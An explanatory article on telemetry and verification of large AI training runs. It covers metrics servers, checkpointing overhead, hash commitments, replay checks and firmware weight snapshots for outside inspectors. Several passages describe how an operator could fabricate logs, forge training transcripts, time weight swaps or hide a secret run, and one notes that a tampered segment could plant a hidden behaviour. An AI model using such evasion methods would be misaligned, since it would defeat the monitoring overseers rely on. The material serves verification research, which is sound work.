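# Monitoring frontier AI training runs through separate telemetry pipelines

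## What a training run reports and who controls the report

Developers train the largest AI models on clusters of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), which work on one model for weeks or months. During training, the cluster produces figures on how well the model is learning, saved copies of the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make it up), logs of its outputs, network traffic, and a power draw that rises and falls with the work. Telemetry means measurements that a running system sends elsewhere for recording or analysis. A separate telemetry pipeline carries these measurements outside the training loop, the program that does the learning, so that the loop doesn't have to stop for them.

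Engineers build such pipelines for themselves, because a fault that nobody notices for a day can waste a day of the cluster's time. Researchers in AI governance have proposed that a regulator or another state could use the same kinds of data to check whether a developer follows agreed rules on training. Engineers can rely on figures that the training program computes about itself, but a foreign inspector cannot, because the developer under inspection wrote the program.

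### One step, from storage to new weights

A run repeats one cycle, the training step, many thousands of times. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) traced this cycle on a cluster of eight-GPU servers at the Chinese company ByteDance. A worker, or rank, is one GPU and the process that controls it from the server's ordinary processor (CPU).

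The step begins with data loading, when the ranks fetch the next batch of training text from storage. At ByteDance, this storage is on a remote cluster, reached over a separate, slower network. Someone watching that network could see how much data the run reads and when, and access to the loading program could reveal which documents it reads.

In the forward pass, the ranks run the batch through the model and compare its predictions with the real text. The size of the error is the loss, the figure engineers watch most. A large model does not fit on one GPU, so developers often split it into groups of consecutive layers, and each group of ranks sends its intermediate results to the next over the network. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradients, which show how to change each weight to lower the loss. The gradients' overall size, called the gradient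 norm, is easy to log, and a sudden jump in it often indicates a problem.

Many copies of the model usually process different parts of the batch in parallel, so they must combine their gradients before updating their weights. This exchange happens in every step, and someone observing the network may be able to detect its timing without decoding any of the values. The step ends with the weight update, which leaves the new weights in GPU memory. The program can then save a snapshot of them, called a checkpoint. Throughout this cycle, the GPUs draw more power while computing than while waiting.

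Monitoring depth is how much such readings reveal, from whether a GPU is busy to the exact weights and training data. Depth matters even to people who can already see the loss. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a fault in which the outputs of a few of the model's sub-networks, often one or two in a layer, grew explosively while the loss hardly moved. StepFun's engineers could see the fault because they also logged the size of each sub-network's output.

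### What a pause costs

*Efficient AllReduce with Stragglers* (2025) explains that most software for exchanging gradients waits until every GPU in a group is ready before moving any data, so the slowest GPU, called the straggler, sets the pace for the rest. In that study's measurements, up to half of all steps lost more than 8 milliseconds this way. Losses were larger at ByteDance. Among 3,079 of the company's jobs from early 2024, Lin and colleagues estimate that stragglers slowed 42.5% by at least a tenth and wasted 10.4% of all GPU time.

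Finding the straggler takes care because the late rank never waits and so shows the shortest exchange, while the other ranks show long ones. Lin and colleagues therefore split each exchange into the time spent moving data and the time a rank spends waiting for its partners to start. They can do this only because their tracing tool synchronizes the clocks on all machines.

A monitor that makes a rank wait turns that rank into a straggler. The useful measure of this delay is overhead, which is the blocking time the monitor adds to a step divided by the normal step time. If each step normally takes 4 seconds and the monitor adds 200 milliseconds, the overhead is 5%, and a 90-day run takes four and a half days longer.

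One of the ByteDance findings, though unrelated to monitoring, shows how such pauses add up. Python occasionally stops a program for some hundreds of milliseconds to clear unused memory. Each rank does this at a different time, and every pause stalls the whole job. When the engineers made all ranks pause together, once every 500 steps, a job with 128 copies of the model ran 12.6% faster. In a hypothetical job where 1,000 ranks each pause for 200 milliseconds once every 500 steps, and each step takes 4 seconds, uncoordinated pauses would interrupt about 86% of steps and add at least 4% overhead. Pausing all ranks together would reduce the overhead to 0.01%.

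Interrupting all the GPUs together on a schedule delays training less than interrupting them separately, but it makes cheating easier. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, should occasionally freeze the chip and copy the weights in its memory. The timing must be random, because an operator who knew it could swap in false weights just beforehand. Shavit's calculations assume one copy per chip every ten days. On 10,000 chips, that makes a thousand interruptions a day, and if each one held up the whole run for a second, the run would lose a little over 1% of its time. Shavit also considers having a central server request rarer, coordinated copies, but the operator might then change the weights before the request reached the chip.

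Measurements that only need collecting are easier to handle. In synchronous reporting, every rank waits until the system has combined or stored the figures, which would have roughly doubled the step time at StepFun. With staging, the rank instead puts its data into a buffer, in spare memory or on another server, and carries on. An asynchronous transfer then moves the data without making the rank wait for a reply. This delays the run less, but the copying still takes processor time and bandwidth that the run may need. Uneven use of these resources can produce stragglers, ranks that fall behind the others, even on identical GPUs. *Straggler Tolerant and Resilient DL Training on Homogeneous GPUs* (2025) attributes training delays of 32% to this uneven use.

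A buffer can also fill up if data arrives faster than the receiving end can process it. Then either the ranks wait for room or the system discards data. Some designs discard data deliberately. ByteDance's tracing tool records one step in ten by default, which loses little for diagnosing slow jobs because a slow job tends to be slow in nearly every step. Engineers can tolerate such gaps, but they are a problem for inspectors because an overflow at the right moment could hide something the operator doesn't want seen. One variant of Shavit's scheme makes the chip wait instead. The chip sends its evidence to a server that the inspector trusts and may not resume work until the server confirms receipt.

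### Separate in speed, dependent in content

An asynchronous pipeline can operate without slowing the training run, but it may still depend on the run's own code for all the data it carries. People easily confuse independence in performance with independence in the source of the data, because an engineer's diagram shows a training cluster connected to a monitoring server in either case.

*Agora* (2026) describes a system for training language models over the internet on machines that volunteers contribute. Each machine sends its GPU use, processed batches, bandwidth and gradient statistics to a gateway that the project runs. This data travels separately from the channel that coordinates training, which could not have carried the volume. The separation is nearly ideal for performance, but it does not make the measurements independent, because contributors own the machines that take them. The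 authenticated connection to the gateway verifies who sent a number but not whether it is true.

False numbers can also look normal. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) simulated cheats who stopped training early and filled the rest of the log with their own earlier gradient statistics plus a little noise. Given one fabricated and one honest run, none of the three statistical detectors tested rated the fabricated run as more suspicious more than 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models had at most 500,000 weights, but the detectors failed because the copied figures came from real training, a reason that does not depend on model size.

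Tamper resistance is how hard it is for the monitored party to alter, suppress or invent data without anyone noticing. It depends mostly on where the data originates.

| Where the reading starts | What it can show | What the operator must do to falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Training program | Loss, gradients, weights, training data | Edit the code |
| Host operating system | Running processes, files, memory use, the machine's own traffic | Alter the system software, with an administrator's rights |
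| Firmware | Chip activity and, in some designs, memory contents | Defeat the check that admits only signed firmware, or tamper with the chip |
| Network equipment | Who sends how much to whom, and the content if nobody has encrypted it | Reconfigure the equipment, route around it or disguise the traffic |
| External sensor | Power, heat, electromagnetic emissions | Tamper with the sensor, or run work that imitates the expected signal |

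Entries lower in the table are further removed from the training program, but not necessarily from the operator, who normally also owns the switches and power meters. A switch provides independent evidence only if someone other than the operator controls it or can check that nobody has changed it.

Firmware looks like the best compromise because it is close enough to the computation to read the weights, and the training program cannot rewrite it. However, Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can break its protections, and therefore adds inspections that look for the damage. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more pessimistic about current chips. They cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities that Intel counted in its own and its rival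 AMD's security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, so they may have to replace the chips, possibly millions of them.

Devices outside the chip avoid much of this, because their makers can design them for security alone and add them to existing clusters. But Baker and colleagues point out that such devices must infer what the chips are doing, with error bars that may leave room for a small undeclared share of the work. Narrowing the error bars might take one sensor or network tap (a device that copies the traffic on a link) for every chip. Taps are also of little use on encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the key.

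How much of this matters depends on who reads the telemetry. The developer's own engineers want detailed data with low overhead, and they have little reason to suspect that their own logs are falsified. A cloud provider that rents out the cluster typically controls the firmware, the network and the power supply, while the customer controls the training program and expects it to stay confidential. The provider therefore has readings that the customer's code cannot forge, but they reveal little about the model. For an outside verifier, such as an auditor or a foreign government, even the provider's readings come from an interested party. Baker and colleagues add that the operator, in turn, needs proof that the verifier's devices are not there for espionage or sabotage.

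### Committing now, checking later

An outside verifier cannot examine everything a run produces, and the operator would not hand it all over. Most verification schemes therefore use a hash commitment. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. The operator gives the verifier the fingerprints during the run and keeps the data. Months later, the verifier can ask for a particular record, hash it and compare the result with the original fingerprint. An operator who has since altered the record, or cannot produce it, fails the check.

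A hash tree makes the method compact. The operator hashes every record, hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until a single root remains, then commits only to that root. To prove later that one record among a million belongs to the tree, the operator shows the record and about twenty intermediate fingerprints. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) used such a tree for training batches and let the verifier choose afterwards which ones to examine.

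The commitment shows only that a record has not changed. If it was false from the start, its fingerprint will match perfectly, so the verifier also has to test the content, for example by replay: repeating that piece of the computation to see whether it gives the recorded result. Replay is expensive, which is why verifiers sample. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the records is false. A random challenge hits a true record with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* challenges all hit true ones with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

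1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

In an example from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), 0.1% of the records are false, and 3,200 challenges have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. This chance does not depend on the total number of records, so 3,200 challenges are enough for a million records or a trillion.

Small frauds are harder to detect. If 0.01% of the records are false, the same checking effort catches the fraud only 27% of the time, and a single false record in a billion would almost certainly go unnoticed. This can matter because altering one stretch of training might be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the chance of catching a cheat who tampered with only one segment was between 1.5% and 12%.

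The formula also assumes that the operator cannot foresee the challenges. Nguyen and colleagues warn against revealing them one at a time during the run, because an operator who has seen the last one can fabricate the rest of the record without risk. The formula further assumes that a false record always fails its test. GPU arithmetic does not repeat exactly, so the test must allow for honest differences, and in one of their trials this tolerance was wide enough to pass a segment in which the cheat had computed only 35 of the 50 steps. If a test catches a false record only half the time, the 96% in the example falls to about 80%.

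These checks cannot detect a secret run that the operator never recorded, because it leaves no fingerprints in the tree to sample. Shavit proposes sampling the chips instead. Inspectors would draw serial numbers at random, examine those chips for signs of tampering, and ask the operator to account for the weights that the firmware logged. Shavit estimates that, for an owner of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, inspectors would need roughly 3,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run the size of PaLM, Google's 2022 large language model.

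## StepFun's separate server for training metrics

StepFun trained Step 3.5 Flash, a language model it released in February 2026, on 4,096 Nvidia H800 GPUs. The model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only 11 billion of its 196 billion weights for any one token (a word or part of a word). In 42 of its 45 layers, a router sends each token to eight of 288 small sub-networks, called experts, and one further expert processes every token. This saves computation but leaves the engineers with about 12,000 experts that can fail individually.

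StepFun logged gradient norms, the spread of tokens over the experts and other figures for every micro-batch, one of the small portions in which a rank works through its share of the batch. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports nearly 6 million messages per step, or about 1,465 per GPU. The report does not break this number down, but a rough calculation gives a similar number per GPU. StepFun divided the layers among eight groups of GPUs and each layer's experts among eight GPUs, so each GPU held about 190 experts. Logging one figure per expert for each of eight micro-batches would already produce about 1,500 messages per GPU.

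### From the GPU to the database

Training software usually uses an all-reduce to combine such figures, an exchange in which every rank contributes its values and receives the result. StepFun says that doing this inside the training loop would have added several seconds to every step.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes the same problem on about 6,000 GPUs. Reflection's software had started a separate exchange for every metric, and each exchange took some time to complete however little data it carried. This is a better explanation than the volume of data, which was probably too small to cause the problem. If a message takes 100 bytes, 6 million of them make 600 megabytes, which is little for 512 servers with eight 200-gigabit links each.

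StepFun moved the combining to a separate metrics server. A measurement now takes this route:

1. The rank computes its own figures and passes them to StepRPC, StepFun's in-house communication software, which sends them to the server while the rank carries on training.
2. On the server, a program called the Message Receiver takes the messages in. It runs in separate processes from the program that does the arithmetic, so heavy calculation need not hold up the intake.
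3. The server keeps the messages in a buffer until the step is complete.
4. Each rank sends an end-of-iteration signal when it has finished the step. The server starts combining the figures only when it has this signal from every rank.
5. The Reduction Processor then combines the figures and writes the results to a database.

The server has to wait for all the ranks because some results are wrong if even one is missing. For example, the largest expert output across 4,095 GPUs doesn't reflect a failing expert on the last one. In an all-reduce, the GPUs themselves have to wait, but with a separate server only the metrics are delayed. The ranks may already be working on the next step when the server finishes the previous one, so engineers can use the metrics to detect a bad weight update but not to prevent it.

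### What the server costs the run

Even with the server, telemetry takes about 100 milliseconds per step. *Step 3.5 Flash* does not give the normal step time, but the overhead would be, for example, 2% if a step lasts 5 seconds or 3.3% if it lasts 3. That is small but worth reducing, since StepFun's engineers reworked the network traffic between GPUs for a gain of at most 5%.

The batch sizes and token counts in the report imply roughly 260,000 steps of pre-training, the long first phase in which the model learns from general text. At 100 milliseconds per step, telemetry took about seven hours in total. An extra 5 seconds per step would have added 15 days.

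The report does not explain what the ranks do in those 100 milliseconds. They still have to do some work, such as computing the figures, copying them out of GPU memory and handing them to StepRPC. It is also unclear whether 100 milliseconds is the average delay or the delay on the slowest rank, which is the one that matters.

Reflection solved the same problem while keeping the all-reduce. Collecting its metrics had added about 15 seconds to each step, so the engineers at first collected them only every 100 steps. This cut the average to 150 milliseconds per step but lost most of the detail over time. They then packed the metrics into large blocks and combined each block in a single exchange. This took about 1 second, which was fast enough to do every ten steps.

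| Method | Delay in a measured step | Steps measured | Average delay per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection, one exchange per metric | 15 s | 1 in 100 | 150 ms |
| Reflection, metrics packed together | 1 s | 1 in 10 | 100 ms |
| StepFun, separate server | 100 ms | All | 100 ms |

StepFun got a reading at every step and Reflection at every tenth step, with the same average delay. The two companies may have logged different amounts of data, so this comparison doesn't show which design is more efficient. StepFun also had to pay for the server, and did not report how many machines it required.

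More detailed readings can add considerably more overhead. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning, reports about 9% for probes that track a model's internal representations, attention patterns and intermediate predictions from layer to layer.

### Lost and late messages

*Step 3.5 Flash* states that the server never lags behind training but gives no measurements to support this. The paper also doesn't describe how the system handles missing messages or server slowdowns.

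An end-of-iteration signal shows that a rank has finished the step, but not that all its messages have arrived, unless StepRPC guarantees in-order delivery or the signal includes a message count. If the network dropped one message in a million, the server would lose about six per step. That would hardly affect an average, but it could hide one of the extreme values that StepFun most needed to see.

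A missing signal would be harder to handle. If a GPU crashes in the middle of a step, it never sends its signal, and a server that followed the published rule exactly would never combine the figures for that step, which are the ones engineers would most like to have after a crash. A time limit would solve the problem, provided the server marked the result as incomplete. StepFun may well use one, but the report does not mention it.

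If each training step took 5 seconds, the server would receive 1.2 million messages per second, so a one-minute stall would leave a backlog of 72 million. The report does not specify whether the buffer could hold that many.

Other developers' reports are not much clearer on this. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a system in which the ranks place their measurements in a queue of limited length and a background thread writes them to disk. The report says that this never blocks or slows training, but gives no figures. A limited queue that never blocks has to discard data when it is full, but the report does not mention any losses.

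Reflection's design is more robust in this respect. Its all-reduce cannot finish until every rank has contributed, so a missing rank can't go unnoticed. The system then writes the combined figures to durable cloud storage and later copies most of them to the engineers' usual tools, so a slow tool delays the data but doesn't lose it. The loss, the gradient norm and a few other core metrics still go straight to those tools by default, and Reflection's on-call engineers need the figures behind their alerts within a minute. Reflection says its earlier system suffered from lags.

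A monitoring server can also fetch the data itself. In *Agora*, the system for training on volunteers' machines, the server regularly collects current figures from the project's own machines, so a machine that fails to respond is easy to spot. The volunteers' machines instead send their figures to a gateway, where missing data could mean a crash, a broken connection or no new data to send. Periodic collection would suit StepFun less well, because collecting data every few seconds would miss much of what happens in individual micro-batches.

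### What the extra detail revealed

StepFun says its detailed logs gave early warning of failures in both the optimizer and the experts. This claim is less well supported for the optimizer, the part of the program that turns gradients into weight changes. StepFun used an optimizer called Muon, which adjusts each matrix of gradients so that the update is about equally strong in every direction. Muon approximates this adjustment by repeating a short series of matrix calculations six times.

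In early experiments, the loss occasionally jumped and did not recover. Restarting from a nearby checkpoint often avoided the jump, which suggested a chance numerical error. Simulations then showed that rounding errors in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, could in rare cases build up into extreme values. The engineers switched the affected calculation to float16, which is more precise, and the jumps did not return. The jumps were visible in the loss itself, and the simulations pointed to the cause, so it is hard to tell how much the server contributed.

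The logs were more useful for "dead" experts, which have stopped contributing to the model. To find them, engineers usually look for experts that receive hardly any tokens. But on an earlier model, StepFun found that an expert could also die while still receiving a normal share of tokens. Its outputs shrank towards zero, and its weights stopped growing or decayed. StepFun therefore recommends logging the norm, or overall size, of each expert's outputs and weights. If the smallest norm in a layer falls while the median stays the same, an expert may be dying.

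The opposite fault, in which an expert's outputs explode, is the one that StepFun's engineers could not see in the loss. To catch it, they compared the largest output norm in a layer with the median. If the experts' norms are *n*₁ to *n*₂₈₈, the max-to-median ratio is

*R* = max(*n*₁, …, *n*₂₈₈) / median(*n*₁, …, *n*₂₈₈).

Suppose 287 experts keep a norm of 10 and the last one grows from 10 to 1,000. The average rises only from 10 to about 13, which could look like normal drift, but the ratio rises from 1 to 100. If all the norms double together, as they might during ordinary training, the ratio stays the same. For the same reason, the ratio would not reveal a fault that affected most of the experts at once.

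The ratio is a good example of why a central server helps. A layer's experts are spread over eight GPUs, and a program can't calculate the median of the whole layer from eight separate medians, so it has to collect the individual values first.

StepFun also worked out why the loss did not reveal the fault. Some pairs of tokens are so common that one expert can specialize in predicting the second token from the first. The model adds up the outputs of all its layers and rescales the sum to a standard size before making a prediction. If the expert contributes *c* × *u* and the rest of the model contributes *v*, the rescaled sum approaches the direction of *u* as *c* grows, so an expert with a large enough output determines the prediction almost by itself. Since that prediction is usually right, the loss does not rise, and training does nothing to stop the growth. Muon makes this worse by keeping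 the updates strong even when the gradients become small.

StepFun then compared three versions of the training run. With no countermeasure, the largest norms in the final layer exploded, while those in a layer nearer the middle stayed stable. Limiting the experts' weights only delayed the explosion, but limiting the values inside the experts prevented it. The loss was practically the same in all three versions, which is convincing evidence that the ratio can reveal something the loss does not. It is less clear how much harm the fault would have done, because StepFun warns of numerical overflow but does not show that the untreated version was a worse model. StepFun also does not say what ratio should trigger an alarm, or how often such an alarm would be false.

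### Checking rules inside the program

Someone still has to decide which figures in logs like StepFun's matter. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, a tool that instead checks whether a training program obeys certain rules while it runs.

The main example is BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights that a project led by the company Hugging Face trained on 384 GPUs in 2022. Most of its layers were split between GPUs, but some small ones were copied, and the copies should have stayed identical. Because of a bug, the software limited the gradients for these layers on only one GPU in each group, so the copies slowly diverged. The loss looked normal, and nobody noticed for ten days.

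A simple rule, that copied weights must be the same on every GPU, would have caught this. Knowing where the rule applies is difficult, because most weights are supposed to differ between GPUs. In the example runs, the rule failed 38 times for every time it held. TrainCheck learns such rules from programs that are known to work. It starts from general templates, such as "these two values are equal" or "this function must change the weights", and looks for cases that fit. It then searches for a condition that separates the cases where the rule holds from those where it fails, and drops the rule if it finds none. A run on two GPUs was enough to learn the BLOOM rule. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug, TrainCheck caught it one step after it first took effect.

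The researchers tested TrainCheck on 20 real errors that did not crash the program or produce an error message. It caught 18 within one step. Detectors that tracked the loss, accuracy and gradient norm caught two, and a tool that checks the dimensions of the data caught one more. Six of the 20 errors came from the study that the researchers had used to design TrainCheck, but TrainCheck also caught 12 of the other 14. Of the two it missed, one made training stop too early and the other left some weights out of a saved checkpoint.

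The comparison does not show how TrainCheck would perform against a system like StepFun's, because the competing detectors had only coarse metrics. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) describes current monitoring as coarse, noisy and only periodically sampled. That description fits Reflection's readings, taken every 100 steps, but it fits StepFun's logs for every micro-batch less well.

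The two systems would probably catch different faults. To save time, TrainCheck records a hash of each block of weights instead of the values. A hash shows whether two copies differ, even by one part in a hundred million, but not how large the values are. TrainCheck could therefore catch the BLOOM bug but would be of little use against exploding experts. StepFun's norms measure size, but two copies can drift apart while their norms remain almost the same.

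TrainCheck's overhead is harder to determine. Jiang and colleagues report a typical overhead of less than 2% with 100 rules, and a worst case in which training took 1.6 times as long. The worst results came from toy models whose steps are so short that any extra work slows them noticeably. However, a program training BERT, a small language model, also slowed down by 17%. In the slides for their talk, they give a more cautious figure of up to 11% in realistic settings.

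None of these figures is much of a guide to a cluster of thousands of GPUs. The researchers used one server with a single GPU and another with eight, and TrainCheck writes its records synchronously, so the training program waits for each one. TrainCheck records everything while learning rules, and a model with 70 million weights on two GPUs produced about 92,000 records per step, some 30 times as many per GPU as at StepFun. During normal checking, it records only what the chosen rules need. Sending these records asynchronously, as StepFun does, would be an obvious improvement, and Jiang and colleagues suggest it.

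False alarms seem manageable if the rules come from similar programs. In tests on 63 programs without known bugs, the false positive rate was below 2% when TrainCheck had learned its rules from five or six examples. With a less suitable example, 48 of the 100 alarms it raised about one faulty program were irrelevant. TrainCheck also can't inspect code written in languages other than Python, and it interferes with tools that compile the program to make it faster. These limits are serious for large runs, which rely heavily on such optimized code.

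Another checker, *TTrace* (2025), found 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used library for distributed training. StepFun built its training software partly on Megatron-LM, so such bugs could well affect a run like the one for Step 3.5 Flash.

### Every figure comes from the training program

StepFun's server receives only what the training program sends, so it cannot verify that a figure is correct. Even when everyone is honest, a bug can make the program measure an expert's output before a faulty operation instead of after it, and the server will record a healthy value. If the program skips an expert altogether, the server may receive no message about it, so there would be no abnormal value to notice.

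The operator could also deliberately change the figures just before StepRPC sends them. TrainCheck does not protect against this, because it works by inserting code into the same program.

An outside verifier who received the whole stream could at least look for contradictions. At StepFun's full batch size, for example, a step contained about 67 million tokens, and the router sent each token to eight experts. Within each layer, the experts' token counts should therefore add up to about 537 million. A careless forger might get this wrong, but one who copied messages from another real run of the same size would pass the test.

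## Copying model weights during training for later checks

A snapshot contains every model weight at one moment, usually together with the optimizer's state, so it reveals more than any other output of a training run. It is also by far the largest. Developers save snapshots mainly to recover from cluster failures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* records 103 recoveries during Reflection's 21.9-day run, about one every five hours. After each failure, the run resumed from its last snapshot.

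Given two of the same snapshots and the data that the run processed between them, a verifier could also repeat that stretch of training and check whether it leads from the first snapshot to the second. This requires frequent snapshots that record the run's actual weights. Engineers can now take frequent snapshots with little overhead, but it is much harder to guarantee that they are authentic.

### Copying while the GPUs keep working

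Most of a snapshot is optimizer state. For a model with 7 billion weights, *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 GB of weights in a 16-bit format and another 82 GB of 32-bit numbers that the optimizer needs to resume training. Together that is nearly 14 bytes per weight.

The simplest method stops all the GPUs until everything is in permanent storage. In Maurya and colleagues' tests, DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, took about 22 seconds to save one GPU's share of this model using its default method. Converting the data into a file format took 3.9 seconds, copying it from the GPU to host memory (the server CPU's ordinary memory) took 1.9 seconds, and writing it to storage took 16.1 seconds. Only the copy to host memory involves the GPU, so training can continue during the other steps.

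With some care, training can continue during the copy. Between two steps, the program lists what it has to save and starts the transfer. GPUs have a separate copy engine for this, and the data travels over the link to the CPU, not over the connections between GPUs, so the next step can begin at once. The forward and backward passes take up most of that step and read the weights without changing them, which leaves plenty of time for copying.

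The copy has to finish before the optimizer starts to overwrite the weights. If it is still running when the update is due, the program has to delay the update. Reflection calls this safeguard a mutation fence. Without it, the snapshot would mix weights from before and after the update, a combination that never existed during the run. Replaying the run would not reproduce those weights, so an honest developer would appear to have cheated.

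Once the data is in host memory, a background process writes it to storage while training continues, over several steps if necessary. Maurya and colleagues reserve a fixed amount of host memory for snapshots, and if it is full, the next snapshot has to wait.

Earlier systems copied data to the CPU much more slowly than the link allows. Such links can carry 25 GB per second or more, but Gemini, a 2023 research system unrelated to Google's model, took about 3 seconds to copy 9.4 GB, according to Maurya and colleagues. The first version of their system, *DataStates-LLM* (2024), extended DeepSpeed with a call that makes the program wait for unfinished copies. In the 2026 version, copying the 7-billion-weight model took 0.6 seconds per GPU, or about 20 GB per second.

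*GoCkpt* (2025) lists the 2024 system and ByteCheckpoint among those that focused on this link. GoCkpt spreads the copying over several steps. It improved on DCP-Async, PyTorch's built-in asynchronous method, by 23% to 51%, but it improved on its researchers' own version of ordinary asynchronous copying by only 1% to 2%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from implementing ordinary asynchronous copying well.

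NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives the best recent figure for how long saving a large model interrupts training. Saving this 550-billion-weight model at first stopped training for about 60 seconds. Asynchronous copying reduced the stop to between 6 and 8 seconds, and further work reduced it to less than 1. The figures come from reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. NVIDIA ran this phase on clusters of roughly 1,000 to over 3,000 GPUs but doesn't say which cluster size the figures are for. Much of the 6 to 8 seconds was probably spent on coordination, because several of the later improvements did not involve faster copying. NVIDIA kept the saving processes running between snapshots, reused the plan for which GPU saves what, and moved the final agreement among the GPUs into the background.

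Reflection saved a 7.7 TB snapshot of Beam, which has 501 billion weights, every 250 training steps. It claims "negligible overhead" but doesn't say how long training stopped for each snapshot. If each step took 4 seconds, a 60-second stop after every 250 steps would add 6% to the run time, and a 1-second stop would add 0.1%. Reflection also used a separate process on each server to save the snapshots, so one that has reached host memory still gets to storage if the training program crashes. The same process could copy other data out of the run, such as the model's internal activations.

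Writing a snapshot to storage can take much longer than copying it from the GPUs to host memory. For example, a model with 1 trillion weights at 14 bytes each would produce a 14 TB snapshot, or 3.4 GB on each of 4,096 GPUs. Each GPU could copy its share to host memory in about 0.07 seconds at 50 GB per second, or about half a second at an eighth of that speed, well within a 5-second training step. Writing all 14 TB to storage at 500 GB per second would take 28 seconds, or nearly six steps. Saving a snapshot every step would require storage that accepts 2.8 TB per second, over four times the peak rate of the supercomputer that Maurya and colleagues used.

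A run of 250,000 steps with a snapshot every 250 steps produces 1,000 snapshots, which take 14,000 TB to store. A developer who only wants to recover from crashes can delete all but the latest few, but a verifier may ask for any of them months later.

### From saved weights to evidence

The developer controls the process that saves these snapshots and could save the weights of some other model instead. Shavit therefore relies on copies that the chip's firmware takes at random moments. Each copy contains only the shard of the weights on that chip. The firmware logs a hash of the shard, and the shard itself goes into the developer's storage, so the verifier sees no weights at this stage.

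A single hash says little about a run, so the developer must also keep a training transcript that explains it. The transcript has three parts:

- the settings, including the random seed and the loss function
- the training data, in the order in which the model processed it
- full snapshots of the model at regular intervals, for which the asynchronous kind would do

A shard of the weights can identify a run because it holds millions or billions of values, and the training settings and data determine them almost completely. A developer who trained on forbidden data can't just submit a list of harmless documents instead, because training on those documents would have led to different weights.

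To check a transcript, the verifier replays parts of it. Shavit takes this test from proof of learning, a method that other researchers devised in 2021 to settle who had trained a model. The verifier picks two neighbouring snapshots, *W*ᵢ and *W*ᵢ₊ₖ, which lie *k* steps apart, starts from *W*ᵢ and trains for *k* steps on the recorded data. This gives a new set of weights, *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ. The segment passes if

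‖*W*ᵢ₊ₖ − *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < *ε*,

that is, if the distance between the recorded and the recomputed weights is below a small tolerance *ε*. Since the developer won't hand over data and weights, the replay would take place on a sealed cluster that both sides trust.

| Part of the scheme | What it proves if it works | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash logged by the firmware | This chip held these values at that time | The chip's firmware, its secret key and its maker |
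| Hashed transcript | The developer has not changed its account since submitting it | The hash function |
| Replay of segments | The recorded data and settings lead from one snapshot to the next | The cluster that runs the replay |
| Inspection of sampled chips | The operator still owns the chip and has not tampered with it | The inspectors and the register of chips |

The scheme depends most on the chip's firmware. The chip must refuse any version that the manufacturer has not signed, as well as older signed versions that did no logging. Shavit worries that a government could get its own chipmaker to sign firmware with a back door, and suggests using security components with published designs that verifiers can examine.

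The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs keep in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests that the chip could either log the program along with the memory, so that the verifier can later work out where the weights were, or run only programs approved by a server the verifier trusts, which is more intrusive. Firmware that freezes a chip at random will also sometimes catch it in the middle of an update, which engineers avoid with the mutation fence. The replay would therefore have to allow for shards that mix weights from two steps.

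### Forged transcripts

A developer who wants to hide a training run needs a false transcript that leads to the real shard. The crudest way is to claim that the shard shows the random weights from which training started, leaving no earlier training to explain. A developer could also report one long run as many short ones, each starting from the final weights of the one before. To address both, Shavit proposes that every run start from weights that the verifier can regenerate using a known random number generator and a short seed.

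Another remedy is to make the developer commit to the settings and the data before training begins, while the chip logs a hash of both. Nobody knows yet what the weights will be when the firmware copies them, so nobody can design a false history that ends at those weights. This suits pre-training, where the data is ready in advance, but it is much harder to apply to reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its training data during training.

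Shavit defines what a good test must do. It must accept a true transcript with high probability. It is *J*-efficient if checking takes at most time *J*, and *F*-hard if no method that runs in less than time *F* can turn the true transcript into a substantially different one that is still likely to pass. A useful test would have a small *J* and an *F* so large that cheating isn't worthwhile.

Nobody had proved such a test secure when Shavit wrote, and he leaves finding a provably secure one as an open problem. Researchers had already broken the original proof-of-learning scheme, and Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger opponent. Unlike someone who steals a model, a developer who breaks the rules knows the true training history and might willingly spend twice the cost of the run to disguise it. The verifier still has one advantage, because it can keep some tests secret until the developer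 has submitted the transcript.

For large models, replaying even a sample of segments takes a lot of computation. In the illustrative run, replaying one segment of 250 steps at 5 seconds each takes about 1,400 GPU-hours. The trusted cluster would need at least 175 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each to hold the 14 TB of weights and optimizer state. With 256 GPUs as fast as the originals, one segment would take between five and six hours, and ten segments a little over two days. Checking those ten segments, which are 1% of the run, would give the verifier a 65% chance of picking at least one false segment if the developer had falsified a tenth of them, but only a 1% chance if just one was false.

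If the developer saved snapshots more often, each replay would take less compute, but there would be more snapshots to store. Shavit thinks developers would accept a total overhead of 1% far more readily than one of 20%, and adds that in arms control, very strict checks may lead to less compliance.

### Why two honest runs disagree

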